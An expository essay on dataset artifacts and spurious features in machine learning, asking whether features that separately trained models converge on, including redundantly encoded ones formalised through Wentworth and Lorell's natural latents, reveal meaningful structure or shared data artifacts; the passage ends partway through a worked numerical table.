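# Redundantly encoded spurious features and the limits of convergence as a guide to meaning

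## Dataset artifacts and the idea that shared learning reveals real structure

A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how people gathered, processed or labelled the data, not from the subject the data are about. Machine-learning systems learn artifacts easily because nothing in their training examples distinguishes these regularities from the ones they are meant to learn.

The usual illustration is a program trained on labelled photographs to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the program can separate them by the colour of the ground. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment. The program does well on its training photographs but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to sort green landscapes from beige ones.

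The animal's shape is the core feature here, the one the task is about. The ground is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training photographs through a link that may not hold elsewhere. A decision rule that relies on the ground is a shortcut. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes several reasons researchers use the word "spurious".

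The story about cows and camels has a factual basis, though the documented case involves only cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that a commercial image-tagging service gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99 percent confidence. For cattle on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, taken in another unusual setting, the closest label was "mammal".

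The same paper also measures the effect with camera traps, which gives stronger evidence than three photographs. Biologists fix these cameras in one spot to take a picture whenever an animal passes, so the background barely changes from picture to picture. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19 percent of new pictures from those locations and 41 percent of pictures from locations outside the training set. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8 and 20 percent, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting, camera type and the scenery left inside the crop may all contribute.

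### What a network learns from its data

The program in the story is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The last layer produces a score for each possible label.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe such a system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers: which operations the network performs and in what order. The data are pairs of inputs and correct answers, here photographs and the words "cow" or "camel". The task is a formula, $L(\theta)$, that measures how far the network's answers with weights $\theta$ fall from the correct ones. The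 learning rule changes the weights step by step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error fastest. The rule moves the weights in the opposite direction, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Training starts from random weights and repeats this update many times.

A network learns to recognize cows without being given a definition of one. If a weak response to green happens to lower its error, the next training step strengthens that response. Suppose nine in ten cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and nine in ten camels stand on sand. A rule based only on the ground would classify 90 percent of the photographs correctly. It would also get about 90 percent right on test photographs held back from the same collection. If the grounds were swapped, so that nine in ten cows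 stood on sand and nine in ten camels on grass, its accuracy would drop to 10 percent.

The background may also be easier to detect than the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the story into a synthetic problem in which the background signal is a hundred times as large as the animal signal, and the two agree in 95 to 99 percent of cases. These numbers are a design choice, not measurements of real photographs, but they illustrate the problem well because the animal is only a slightly better guide than the background on the training data, and its signal is much weaker.

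Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe an even simpler case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. No test set with the original layout could have exposed this, since all three rules would give the right answers on it.

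Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, because it detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Agreement between two very different architectures is therefore better evidence of real structure than agreement between two copies of one. But this advantage applies only to artifacts that one of the two architectures cannot use, and many architectures can detect green.

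A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that a model computes and can use for prediction. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define it as a scalar function of the input, that is, a single number computed from an input such as a photograph. The number might be high when the photograph contains grass and low when it does not. A representation is the whole list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Two photographs with similar lists are similar in that layer's representation, even if they look different to a person.

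Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether a representation contains some piece of information. The probe is a simple classifier, a weighted sum with a cut-off, which they train on the network's recorded internal activity without changing the network itself. With the cow and camel network, they would feed in photographs labelled "grass" or "sand", record one layer's activity for each, and train the probe to predict the ground from that activity. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the layer carries information about the ground. This does not show whether the network uses that information to classify the animal, because a network that recognised cows by shape alone might still encode the colour of the grass.

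### Texture, background and wording

The three standard kinds of artifact are backgrounds (such as the cow's pasture), textures, and annotation habits. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) formalizes the background problem. An image's foreground determines its label, its background determines some other attribute, and the problem arises when the label and the attribute are correlated in the training data. Texture is the surface pattern of an object, such as fur or wrinkled skin, which can identify an animal regardless of its outline. Annotation habits are found mostly in text. People who write or label sentences for a dataset fall into patterns of wording, and a model can predict the label from these patterns without using what the sentence means.

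The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists hospital identifiers in medical images and photographers' tags in ordinary ones as spurious features. It also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. A signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is purely an accident of data collection. The correlation between cows and pasture is a mixed case, because cows do spend much of their time on grass, but photographers also choose where to point the camera.

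### Why agreement between models looks like evidence

Suppose many research groups train networks with different architectures and random starting weights, and the same feature appears in all of them. The feature may belong to the structure of the world, but even if it does, we would need a further argument to conclude that people can understand it because they live in the same world.

In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple learned connection. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network trained on photographs of objects could be joined to one trained on photographs of places and still perform well. But early work on convergent learning also found features that appeared in one network and not in others. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*,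 judged the evidence mixed and cited later experiments in which networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data still learned different representations.

Olah and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. They proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their examples were simple detectors for curves and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, which they found in four different families of vision network. They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. They also warned that two networks can seem to share a feature when they do not, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies might respond to nearly the same pictures.

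The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases his natural abstraction hypothesis on how the world is structured. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) starts from the observation that a small summary of a system usually contains all the information about it that matters far away. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but predicting how the gearbox behaves requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth also claims that such summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn them. Chan, Lang and Jenner explain the reasoning with a mouse that has to track where a cat is and which way it is moving. The mouse doesn't need to know the position of each hair, and neither does almost any other creature with an interest in the cat.

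A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested splitting the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that useful summaries of the world exist. The second, which is much stronger, is that there is only one natural set of them, and this is the claim that implies two minds would match.

Huh and colleagues made the boldest claim about convergence. They proposed that images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and that models' representations approach a shared statistical model of that reality as the models grow and train on more varied tasks. They compared 78 vision models by checking, for each picture, how far two models agreed on which other pictures were its nearest neighbours. The models that did best across a range of tasks were also the most alike. Language models and vision models also became more alike as they improved, though the agreement score reached only 0.16 out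 of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong. More recently, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the trend with model capacity weakens under stricter measures of agreement. Simon and colleagues write that the extent of the convergence is not fully known and depends on the choice of measure, citing Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

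If features recur across models, interpretability researchers can build what Olah and colleagues imagine as a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on model after model. If they mostly do not, researchers must start again with each new model. The question matters more for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. People care about trees and other people, not about arrangements of particles, so an instruction to protect them is only as good as the match between the human concept and the machine's. On Wentworth's hypothesis, that match would come about largely by itself. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) still conclude that convergence is to a large extent the default, citing babies who learn a word from a handful of examples and networks that contain recognisably human concepts.

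Models that share data share its artifacts. Fifty networks trained on the cow and camel photographs, from random starting points and with a dozen architectures, may all end up with a feature for green ground. Their agreement shows only that something common to all the runs favours that feature, which could be the photographs they share. More data won't necessarily remove the artifacts, since Geirhos and colleagues find systematic biases in very large datasets too. Agreement with human concepts has the same weakness. The reader who split Wentworth's hypothesis also noted that a model trained on pictures with English captions has an incentive to learn English-language concepts. It would have that incentive whether or not the concepts were natural. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger account of what fixes a representation's content, the Platonic hypothesis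 "risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation". The problem is worse when the spurious feature is something real that everyone understands, as grass is. A network with a grass detector has learned something true about the world, but that doesn't enable it to recognise a cow on a beach.

An artifact is redundant if a model could recover the same information from many separate parts of the data, as it could detect grass in almost any patch of a pasture photo. Redundancy of this kind is half of what Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent, their mathematical candidate for a concept that different minds can share. Are dataset artifacts redundant in this sense, and do separately trained models converge on the same ones? If so, what distinguishes these artifacts from meaningful abstractions?

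## What makes a feature spurious, and what would make it meaningful

Machine-learning researchers call features spurious for several different reasons, and a feature can be spurious by one standard but not by another. "Meaningful" has no settled definition either. Whether convergence identifies meaningful features depends a good deal on which senses of the two words we use.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither quantity causes the other, so that chance or some third quantity explains it. Bell and Wang, in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers rely on this causal rule. Researchers instead judge a correlation by what it does in practice, and Bell and Wang identified four complaints: it will not generalise to new data, it is irrelevant to the task, a human would not use it, or it is socially or ethically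 harmful. Harm is a reason not to use a feature however good its link to the label, so it can be set aside here. The other three complaints and the causal rule give four definitions of a spurious correlation.

### Four definitions of "spurious"

The first definition concerns change. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, likewise apply the word to features whose link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) puts this formally. It splits an input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$, such that for a label $y$

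$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

In the cow and camel example, cows have the same range of shapes in both collections of photographs, but the share of them standing on grass differs.

This definition depends on which collections are compared. If every cow in them is photographed on grass, grass counts as a core feature. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut can also hold in data from a new source, so a model may pass an external test while still relying on it.

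The causal definition is meant to avoid this dependence on the test set. *Probing the Probes* (2025) counts a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. Taken strictly, a causal rule counts some reliable features as spurious. The moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tide and brightness are correlated although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang point out that this correlation is technically spurious but stable enough to predict tides fairly well. In photographs, a strict rule would make even the outline of a cow spurious, because the animal causes the outline and not the reverse. A more workable version therefore calls a feature spurious only if it neither causes the label nor shares with it a stable mechanism, such as cow anatomy or the moon.

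A third definition depends on what the designer wanted. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The same feature can be spurious for one task and relevant for another. The water behind a duck is spurious if we want to sort birds by appearance, but relevant if we want to sort them by where they live, in which case the duck's own features are spurious.

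The last definition depends on whether people can recognise the feature. It draws on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which describes features that predict labels well but are "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The paper's formal definition, given below, measures only brittleness, meaning how easily a small change to the image disrupts the feature. Brittleness implies incomprehensibility only if the changes are too small for people to notice.

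Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field has no unified definition, and they propose one that compares two features at a time. For example, a network that sorts animal photographs by the ground gives different labels to two pictures of the same animal on different ground. The labels should match, so the network scores $-1$. It gives the same label to two pictures of different animals on the same ground. Those labels should differ, so it scores $+1$. The "shortcut bias" is half the gap between the two scores, which here is 1, the maximum. A network that sorted by the animal would score 0 on both kinds of pair, so its bias would be 0.

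This measure is useful, but it requires photographs in which the two features disagree. Li and colleagues also define a core feature as one that matches the label on every input. If all cows stood on grass and all camels on sand, the ground would be a core feature by this definition, but it would still be spurious under the definition based on intent.

Other papers combine several criteria. *SHORTKIT-ML*, for example, describes shortcuts as non-causal, irrelevant to the task and unstable when the data shift. Combining these criteria is harmless when they agree, but they often conflict.

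### Where the definitions disagree

Cows graze, so their correlation with grass has a stable mechanism behind it and would exist even if nobody photographed them. By the workable causal definition, grass is therefore a legitimate clue to a cow. Its link to the label still weakens on beaches and in barns, and someone who wants a program that recognises the animal did not intend the program to rely on grass. Under the definition based on human recognition, grass is not spurious, because everyone can see it.

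Football photographs raise a similar problem. Photographers have to stay off the pitch, so they tend to use lenses with a long focal length, which magnify distant players and often blur the crowd behind them. A network could use these effects as a sign of football. They are a dataset artifact because they come from how people took the pictures, but they have a stable, simple explanation. This cue would fail on a parent's phone snapshot of the same game. How strongly camera settings correlate with subject matter in real collections is an empirical question.

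A hospital's identity can also carry real information about a patient's likely risk. *RoentMod* lists differences between institutions, both in how images look and in how often an outcome occurs, among the established causes of shortcut learning in chest X-rays. A model that can identify the hospital from an image makes better predictions as long as it is used in the same hospitals. But the doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in and needs the model to provide information about the lungs.

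The knee X-rays are a more extreme case. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports scores of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The score is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient who avoided the item above a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. These scores are modest, but still far higher than they should be, because a knee doesn't show whether someone avoids beer or beans.

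According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, such networks often rely on differences in X-ray equipment and on markers of the clinical site. A related conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), makes that explanation more plausible. It identified the clinical centre from the same collection of X-rays with over 95 percent accuracy, and found that patients and outcomes varied significantly between centres. If diets vary too, a network can predict the centre from the image and the diet from the centre. Both correlations would be real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that knees reveal what people eat.

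Removing these cues helped only slightly. Hill told Dartmouth Health that the network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken, and that when the researchers blocked one cue, it learned another it had not used before.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues separates usefulness from human recognition more cleanly than any of these cases. It used adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations act on patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to noise or to the odd geometry of high-dimensional data.

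They define a feature $f$ as a function from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst alteration $\delta$ that an adversary may make, within a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

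$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can exploit it to make the network misclassify a photograph after a tiny change.

To show that such features exist in standard datasets, the researchers started with a normally trained network. They took a photograph of one class, such as a dog, and changed the pixels very slightly until the network classified it as another, such as a cat. They then labeled the picture "cat", although to a person it still looked like a dog and the label was wrong. They did this for a whole training set, trained a new network only on these altered pictures, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

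The new network did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, it reached 63.3 percent accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent for normal training and 10 percent for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it reached 87.9 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for normal training.

In that version the researchers chose each new label at random. A small amount of the accuracy could have come from visible features, because the alterations might have strengthened them slightly. Gabriel Goh tested for this leakage and found some. A second version addresses this problem with a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would label the dogs in the test set as cats, so visible features would lower its accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and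 64.4 percent on the restricted ImageNet, still well above chance.

Eric Wallace objected that this is a special case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. The first network was trained on correct labels, and some of what it learned passed to the second. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the description but replied that only the non-robust features could have transferred that knowledge. That seems right, at least for the fixed-rule version. They also acknowledged that their explanation does not cover every adversarial example, because Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not use such features, and a network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures from them. So some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, and others may be bugs.

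Different networks seem to converge on the same features, even ones that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues used a single network to make the fixed-rule pictures, then trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the first network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

None of this settles whether the patterns come from cats themselves or from how people assembled the pictures. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. High accuracy on them therefore rules out accidents of the particular training pictures, but not traces of cameras, compression or selection that run through the whole collection.

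The table sets the five cases against the four definitions. "Yes" means that the definition counts the feature as spurious.

| Case | Link changes between environments | No causal link or shared stable mechanism | Designer did not intend it | People cannot recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind a cow | Yes, on beaches | No, because cows graze | Yes, if the task is to name the animal | No |
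| Long lens in a football photo | Yes, for phone snapshots | No, because photographers stay off the pitch | Yes | Partly: photographers might notice |
| Hospital identity as a sign of disease | Yes, at a new hospital | Debatable: some hospitals receive sicker patients | Yes | Depends on the trace; a visible marker is easy to see |
| Knee X-ray cues that predict beer drinking | Probably, at other clinics | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
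| Imperceptible patterns | No on new photos from the same collection; yes if an adversary alters them | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

The intent column records what we wanted from the model. It has the same entry in every row, so it is a poor guide to what kind of thing a feature is. The causal column is the most informative about the world but also the hardest to fill in.

### What would make a feature meaningful

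In the weakest sense, a feature is meaningful if it tracks stable structure in the world that would exist whether or not anyone had collected a dataset. The angle of Wentworth's gear is meaningful in this sense, but so is grass. This sense is easy to satisfy because it doesn't specify what the feature must be a good guide to.

Philosophers of science usually also require that a feature support induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the imperceptible patterns to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, something is "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ and blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different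 colours for emeralds after $t$. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that we may extend them to new cases, and asked what makes a predicate projectible.

We can't call "grue" spurious just because its definition mentions a time or depends on other colour words, since "green" can be defined the same way. If "bleen" means blue before $t$ and green after it, then "green" means "grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because our practices have entrenched it.

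The network trained on cows and camels has a similar problem. "Cow" and "green ground" fit the training photographs almost equally well, and they differ only in photographs the network hasn't seen. More pictures from the same pastures won't help the network tell them apart, just as more emeralds dug up before $t$ won't help Goodman tell "green" from "grue".

W. V. Quine replied to Goodman by appealing to evolution. We notice green things and not grue ones because tracking green helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity. Richard Boyd, one of several philosophers whom Buckner describes as following Quine, looked for the reason in the world itself. He defined a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Common descent and shared biology give cows their hooves, horns and stomachs, so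 seeing a few of these properties justifies a guess about the rest. Standing on grass belongs to the cluster only loosely, because a cow that leaves the grass keeps its other properties.

An even stricter requirement is intervention, meaning that we can change one thing by changing the other. Replanting a field won't turn a camel into a cow, but neither will redrawing the animal's outline in a photograph, so for pictures it is more informative to change the animal and see which features change. If we replace the cow with a camel and leave the field alone, the outline changes and the ground stays as it was.

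In the last sense, a feature is meaningful if it matches a concept people already have. This sense is independent of the others. Buckner's example is the plumage of birds that have a fourth type of colour receptor. Contrasts that look bland to us may be vivid to the birds and may determine which mates they choose. These colours are real and support good predictions, although most people have no concept of them.

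### Buckner's case for a theory of artifacts

Buckner argues that imperceptible patterns could be artifacts in the signal-processing sense: systematic products of the interaction between the world and the instrument that records or analyses it. Much of the debate had assumed that they must be either noise or signal. The results of Ilyas and colleagues show that at least some of the patterns are not noise, since they predict labels on new pictures, but those patterns could still be artifacts rather than features of cats and dogs.

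Artifacts of this kind can be informative. A lens flare shows where the light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light. During a fellowship in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The zigzag pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but no one would call it a property of the forest. In the Gibbs phenomenon, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but is a poor guide to the signal's height.

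According to Buckner, whether scientists should use such patterns or throw them away depends on where a pattern comes from and what we want it for. If we discarded every pattern we can't recognise, we would lose those that a network can detect and we can't, like the birds' colours. Purpose can also change the answer, as with intent above. One fan counted 721 lens flares in a *Star Trek* film, but they were not artifacts in the sense of unwanted effects, because the director wanted them there.

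Buckner therefore asks for a theory of artifacts for deep learning, starting with a classification of non-robust features and an account of which design choices produce each kind. One precedent is the faint checkerboard patterns that image-generating networks used to leave in their pictures. Researchers were able to reduce these patterns after tracing them to how the step size of one operation interacted with the input.

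Buckner also recommends triangulation, a practice borrowed from sociology. Researchers would run many different machine-learning methods on the same data and treat a feature that keeps appearing as less likely to be an artifact. Like the argument from convergence, this relies on agreement across methods, and how far it works depends on what he means by "artifact." Varying the method can expose an artifact that one kind of network creates, but not one that is already in the shared data. He adds that until we know which design choices produce which features, we don't know what to vary.

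His final proposal is to use intervention to test whether a feature is meaningful. Treating his migraines would have changed nothing about the forest. But if a network found an inscrutable pattern in proteins that let scientists make a protein fold as they wish, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not just an artifact. Buckner thinks requiring this everywhere may be too strict, since some sciences manage with patterns that hold across many situations but that nobody can manipulate. For photographs of animals, it is often more realistic to require only that a pattern hold across many situations, because we can rarely experiment on the subject.

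### Keeping "real", "useful" and "understood" apart

From here on, "spurious" means that a feature's link to the label need not hold elsewhere, whether or not anyone has found a place where it fails. This is the sense used for the cows and camels, and it slightly widens the first of the four meanings. It suits datasets, where changed environments are often the only evidence available, and it still counts grass and hospital identity as spurious. The designer's intention determines only which feature is the core one. Causal mechanisms matter when we ask why a link holds and how far it can be trusted, which also determines whether a feature is meaningful in Boyd's sense. Whether humans recognize a feature does not affect whether it is spurious.

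A feature can be any combination of real, useful and understood. Grass is real and understood, but it doesn't help on a beach. The birds' colours are real and useful, though most people don't understand them. Buckner's migraine was useful and he understood it, but it was not a feature of the forest.

Convergence is most directly evidence that a feature is useful, since a feature that many networks share probably helped all of them with the data they had in common. Whether the feature is real beyond those data is a separate question, and so is whether people would understand it, which requires evidence about people.

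## What it means for a feature to be redundantly encoded

A feature is redundant across the parts of one input when many of those parts reveal it, as almost any patch of a pasture photograph reveals the grass. This sense matters most here, but researchers also use "redundant" in three other senses.

A regularity is redundant across examples if it recurs in so many photographs that half the collection is enough to learn it. Two features are redundant with each other if they carry the same information about the label, as the ground and the animal's outline do whenever they agree. A network's units are redundant if many of them carry the same information, so that deleting one changes little. This last kind of redundancy is a property of the network rather than the data, and it matters to anyone trying to remove a feature from a trained model.

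A feature can be redundant in one sense and not in another. If a photographer's signature appeared in the corner of every waterbird picture, it would recur across examples and duplicate the bird's information about the label, but it would occupy only one patch of each picture. If a single picture came from a camera with a strong yellow tint, the tint would be in every patch of that picture and in no other picture.

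### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell give the most precise account of redundancy across parts. They divide the observations into parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as the patches of a photograph. They then define two conditions that a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the observations, may satisfy.

A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a mediator if the parts are independent of one another once we know its value:

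$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{j} P(X_j \mid \Lambda).$$

Their standard example is a die of unknown bias. Before we know the bias, early rolls help us predict later ones, because a run of sixes suggests a loaded die. The bias is a mediator, meaning that it accounts for everything the rolls have in common, so once we know it, early rolls no longer help us predict later ones.

A latent variable $\Lambda'$ is a redund if each part determines it without help from the others. Real data rarely satisfy this exactly, so the working definition allows a small error $\varepsilon$:

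$$H(\Lambda' \mid X_i) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about $\Lambda'$ that remains after we see part $X_i$. The result of a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty before we see it and none after.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the condition with the colour of a bicycle. If the parts are small patches of a picture of the bicycle, we can read its colour from any of them. But the condition must hold for every $i$, so a single patch that gives no clue to the colour, such as one showing only tyre or sky, is enough to break it.

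A natural latent satisfies both conditions. An example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container, once it has evened out. A thermometer in any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, so temperature is a redund. Given the temperature, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about those in a distant chunk, so temperature is also a mediator.

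Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of every molecule is a mediator, because once we know it, no part gives us further information about another. A constant, such as the number 7, is a redund, because we know it whichever part we look at. A mediator must contain enough information and a redund must not contain too much, and many systems have no latent variable that is both. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines by itself.

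### Why a mediator determines every redund

The central theorem in *Natural Latents* is that any mediator determines any redund over the same parts. In the simplest case, with two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$, a mediator is the only channel through which they can share information. A redund is information that both parts contain, so it must have come through that channel, and we can read it from the mediator.

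In the approximate case, the same reasoning gives a bound on how much uncertainty about the redund can remain once we know the mediator:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\leq\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The first term on the right, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the two parts share once $\Lambda$ is known. It is zero for an exact mediator. The other two terms are each at most $\varepsilon$ by the redundancy condition. If all three are zero, the mediator $\Lambda$ completely determines the redund $\Lambda'$. Otherwise, both parts would share whatever $\Lambda$ left undetermined about $\Lambda'$, so they would not be independent given $\Lambda$.

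Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical case. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority from the first batch is only an approximate redund, because the second batch might have a different majority if the coin is almost fair. This seldom happens, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

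The theorem bears directly on convergence. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob chooses as his. Only natural latents give her this guarantee. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, which is a mediator because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable would then have to be a function of $X_1$, and by the same argument of $X_2$, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural, each determines the other.

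These conditions don't restrict where a redund comes from. For example, half the photographs in a collection showing a blank wall might come from a camera with a yellowish tint and half from one with a bluish tint. Any patch is enough to identify the camera. If the remaining variation is random noise in each pixel, the patches are independent once we know the camera. The camera's identity is then a natural latent over the patches, just as temperature is over chunks of gas, even though it has nothing to do with the wall and reflects only how someone took the pictures. Every model that fully explains the statistical dependence between the patches must contain it. Two such models would therefore be guaranteed to agree about the camera as strongly as they would about temperature.

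This case isn't a fluke. *Natural Abstractions* sets out Wentworth's explanation of why most information in the world is not redundant. Physical interactions are local, and noise degrades a message at each step, so only information that travels with very little loss turns up in many distant places. A camera's quirks meet that requirement easily, because a single lens, sensor and set of processing steps handles the whole frame, so any quirk can reach every patch directly.

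### When the theorem applies

The guarantee depends on assumptions that many trained networks do not meet. Alice and Bob must agree on the whole probability distribution of the observations, which for photographs means the probability of every possible arrangement of patches. A classifier learns only the probability of a label given a photograph, so it does not have to model how one patch of pasture resembles the next. If it can recognise a cow by its outline, it may discard all information about the ground, and the theorem does not rule this out.

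Networks trained to generate images or predict the next word come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because their task is to model the observations. But the theorem covers only latent variables that account for all the dependence between the parts, and we can't assume that a given layer of a network does so. If classifiers converge on a background or a camera trace, something other than the theorem must explain it, such as how useful the feature is or how easily a network can extract it.

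Two learners with different data may also learn different distributions. If one was trained on photographs of cows only in pastures and the other on photographs of cows only on beaches, they would predict different patches around a cow. Pooling their photographs would create a third distribution, possibly with different natural latents.

The last restriction concerns the word "determines". Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that information theory ignores how hard a quantity is to compute. Their example is a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. A message scrambled this way contains all the information in the original, but is useless to anyone who needs to read it. Similarly, a mediator might mathematically determine the colour of the ground even though a linear probe finds no trace of it. The theorem is about what information a model must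 contain, whereas most experiments on convergence compare how networks encode it.

### The ground and the animal, patch by patch

Some made-up numbers for the cow and camel photographs show how the redundancy condition treats a background. Suppose grass and sand are equally common, and each patch alone reveals which one it is with 98 percent accuracy. This includes the two patches that contain the animal, since some ground shows around its legs. For a yes-or-no question that we would answer wrongly with probability $p$, the remaining uncertainty is

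$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.02$ this gives 0.14 bits, down from 1 bit before we saw the patch.

The animal is visible in only two patches. With any other patch, we have to guess the animal from the ground, which matches it in 95 percent of the photographs. Our guess is right if we read the ground correctly and it matches the animal, or if we misread the ground and it doesn't match. The probability of a correct guess is $0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$, so about 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the animal remain.

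If the ground matches the animal only half the time in a new collection, we can't learn anything about the animal from a patch that doesn't include it.

| Uncertainty left after seeing one patch without the animal | Ground matches animal in 95% of photos | Ground matches animal in 50% of photos |
|---|---|---|
| About the ground | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits |
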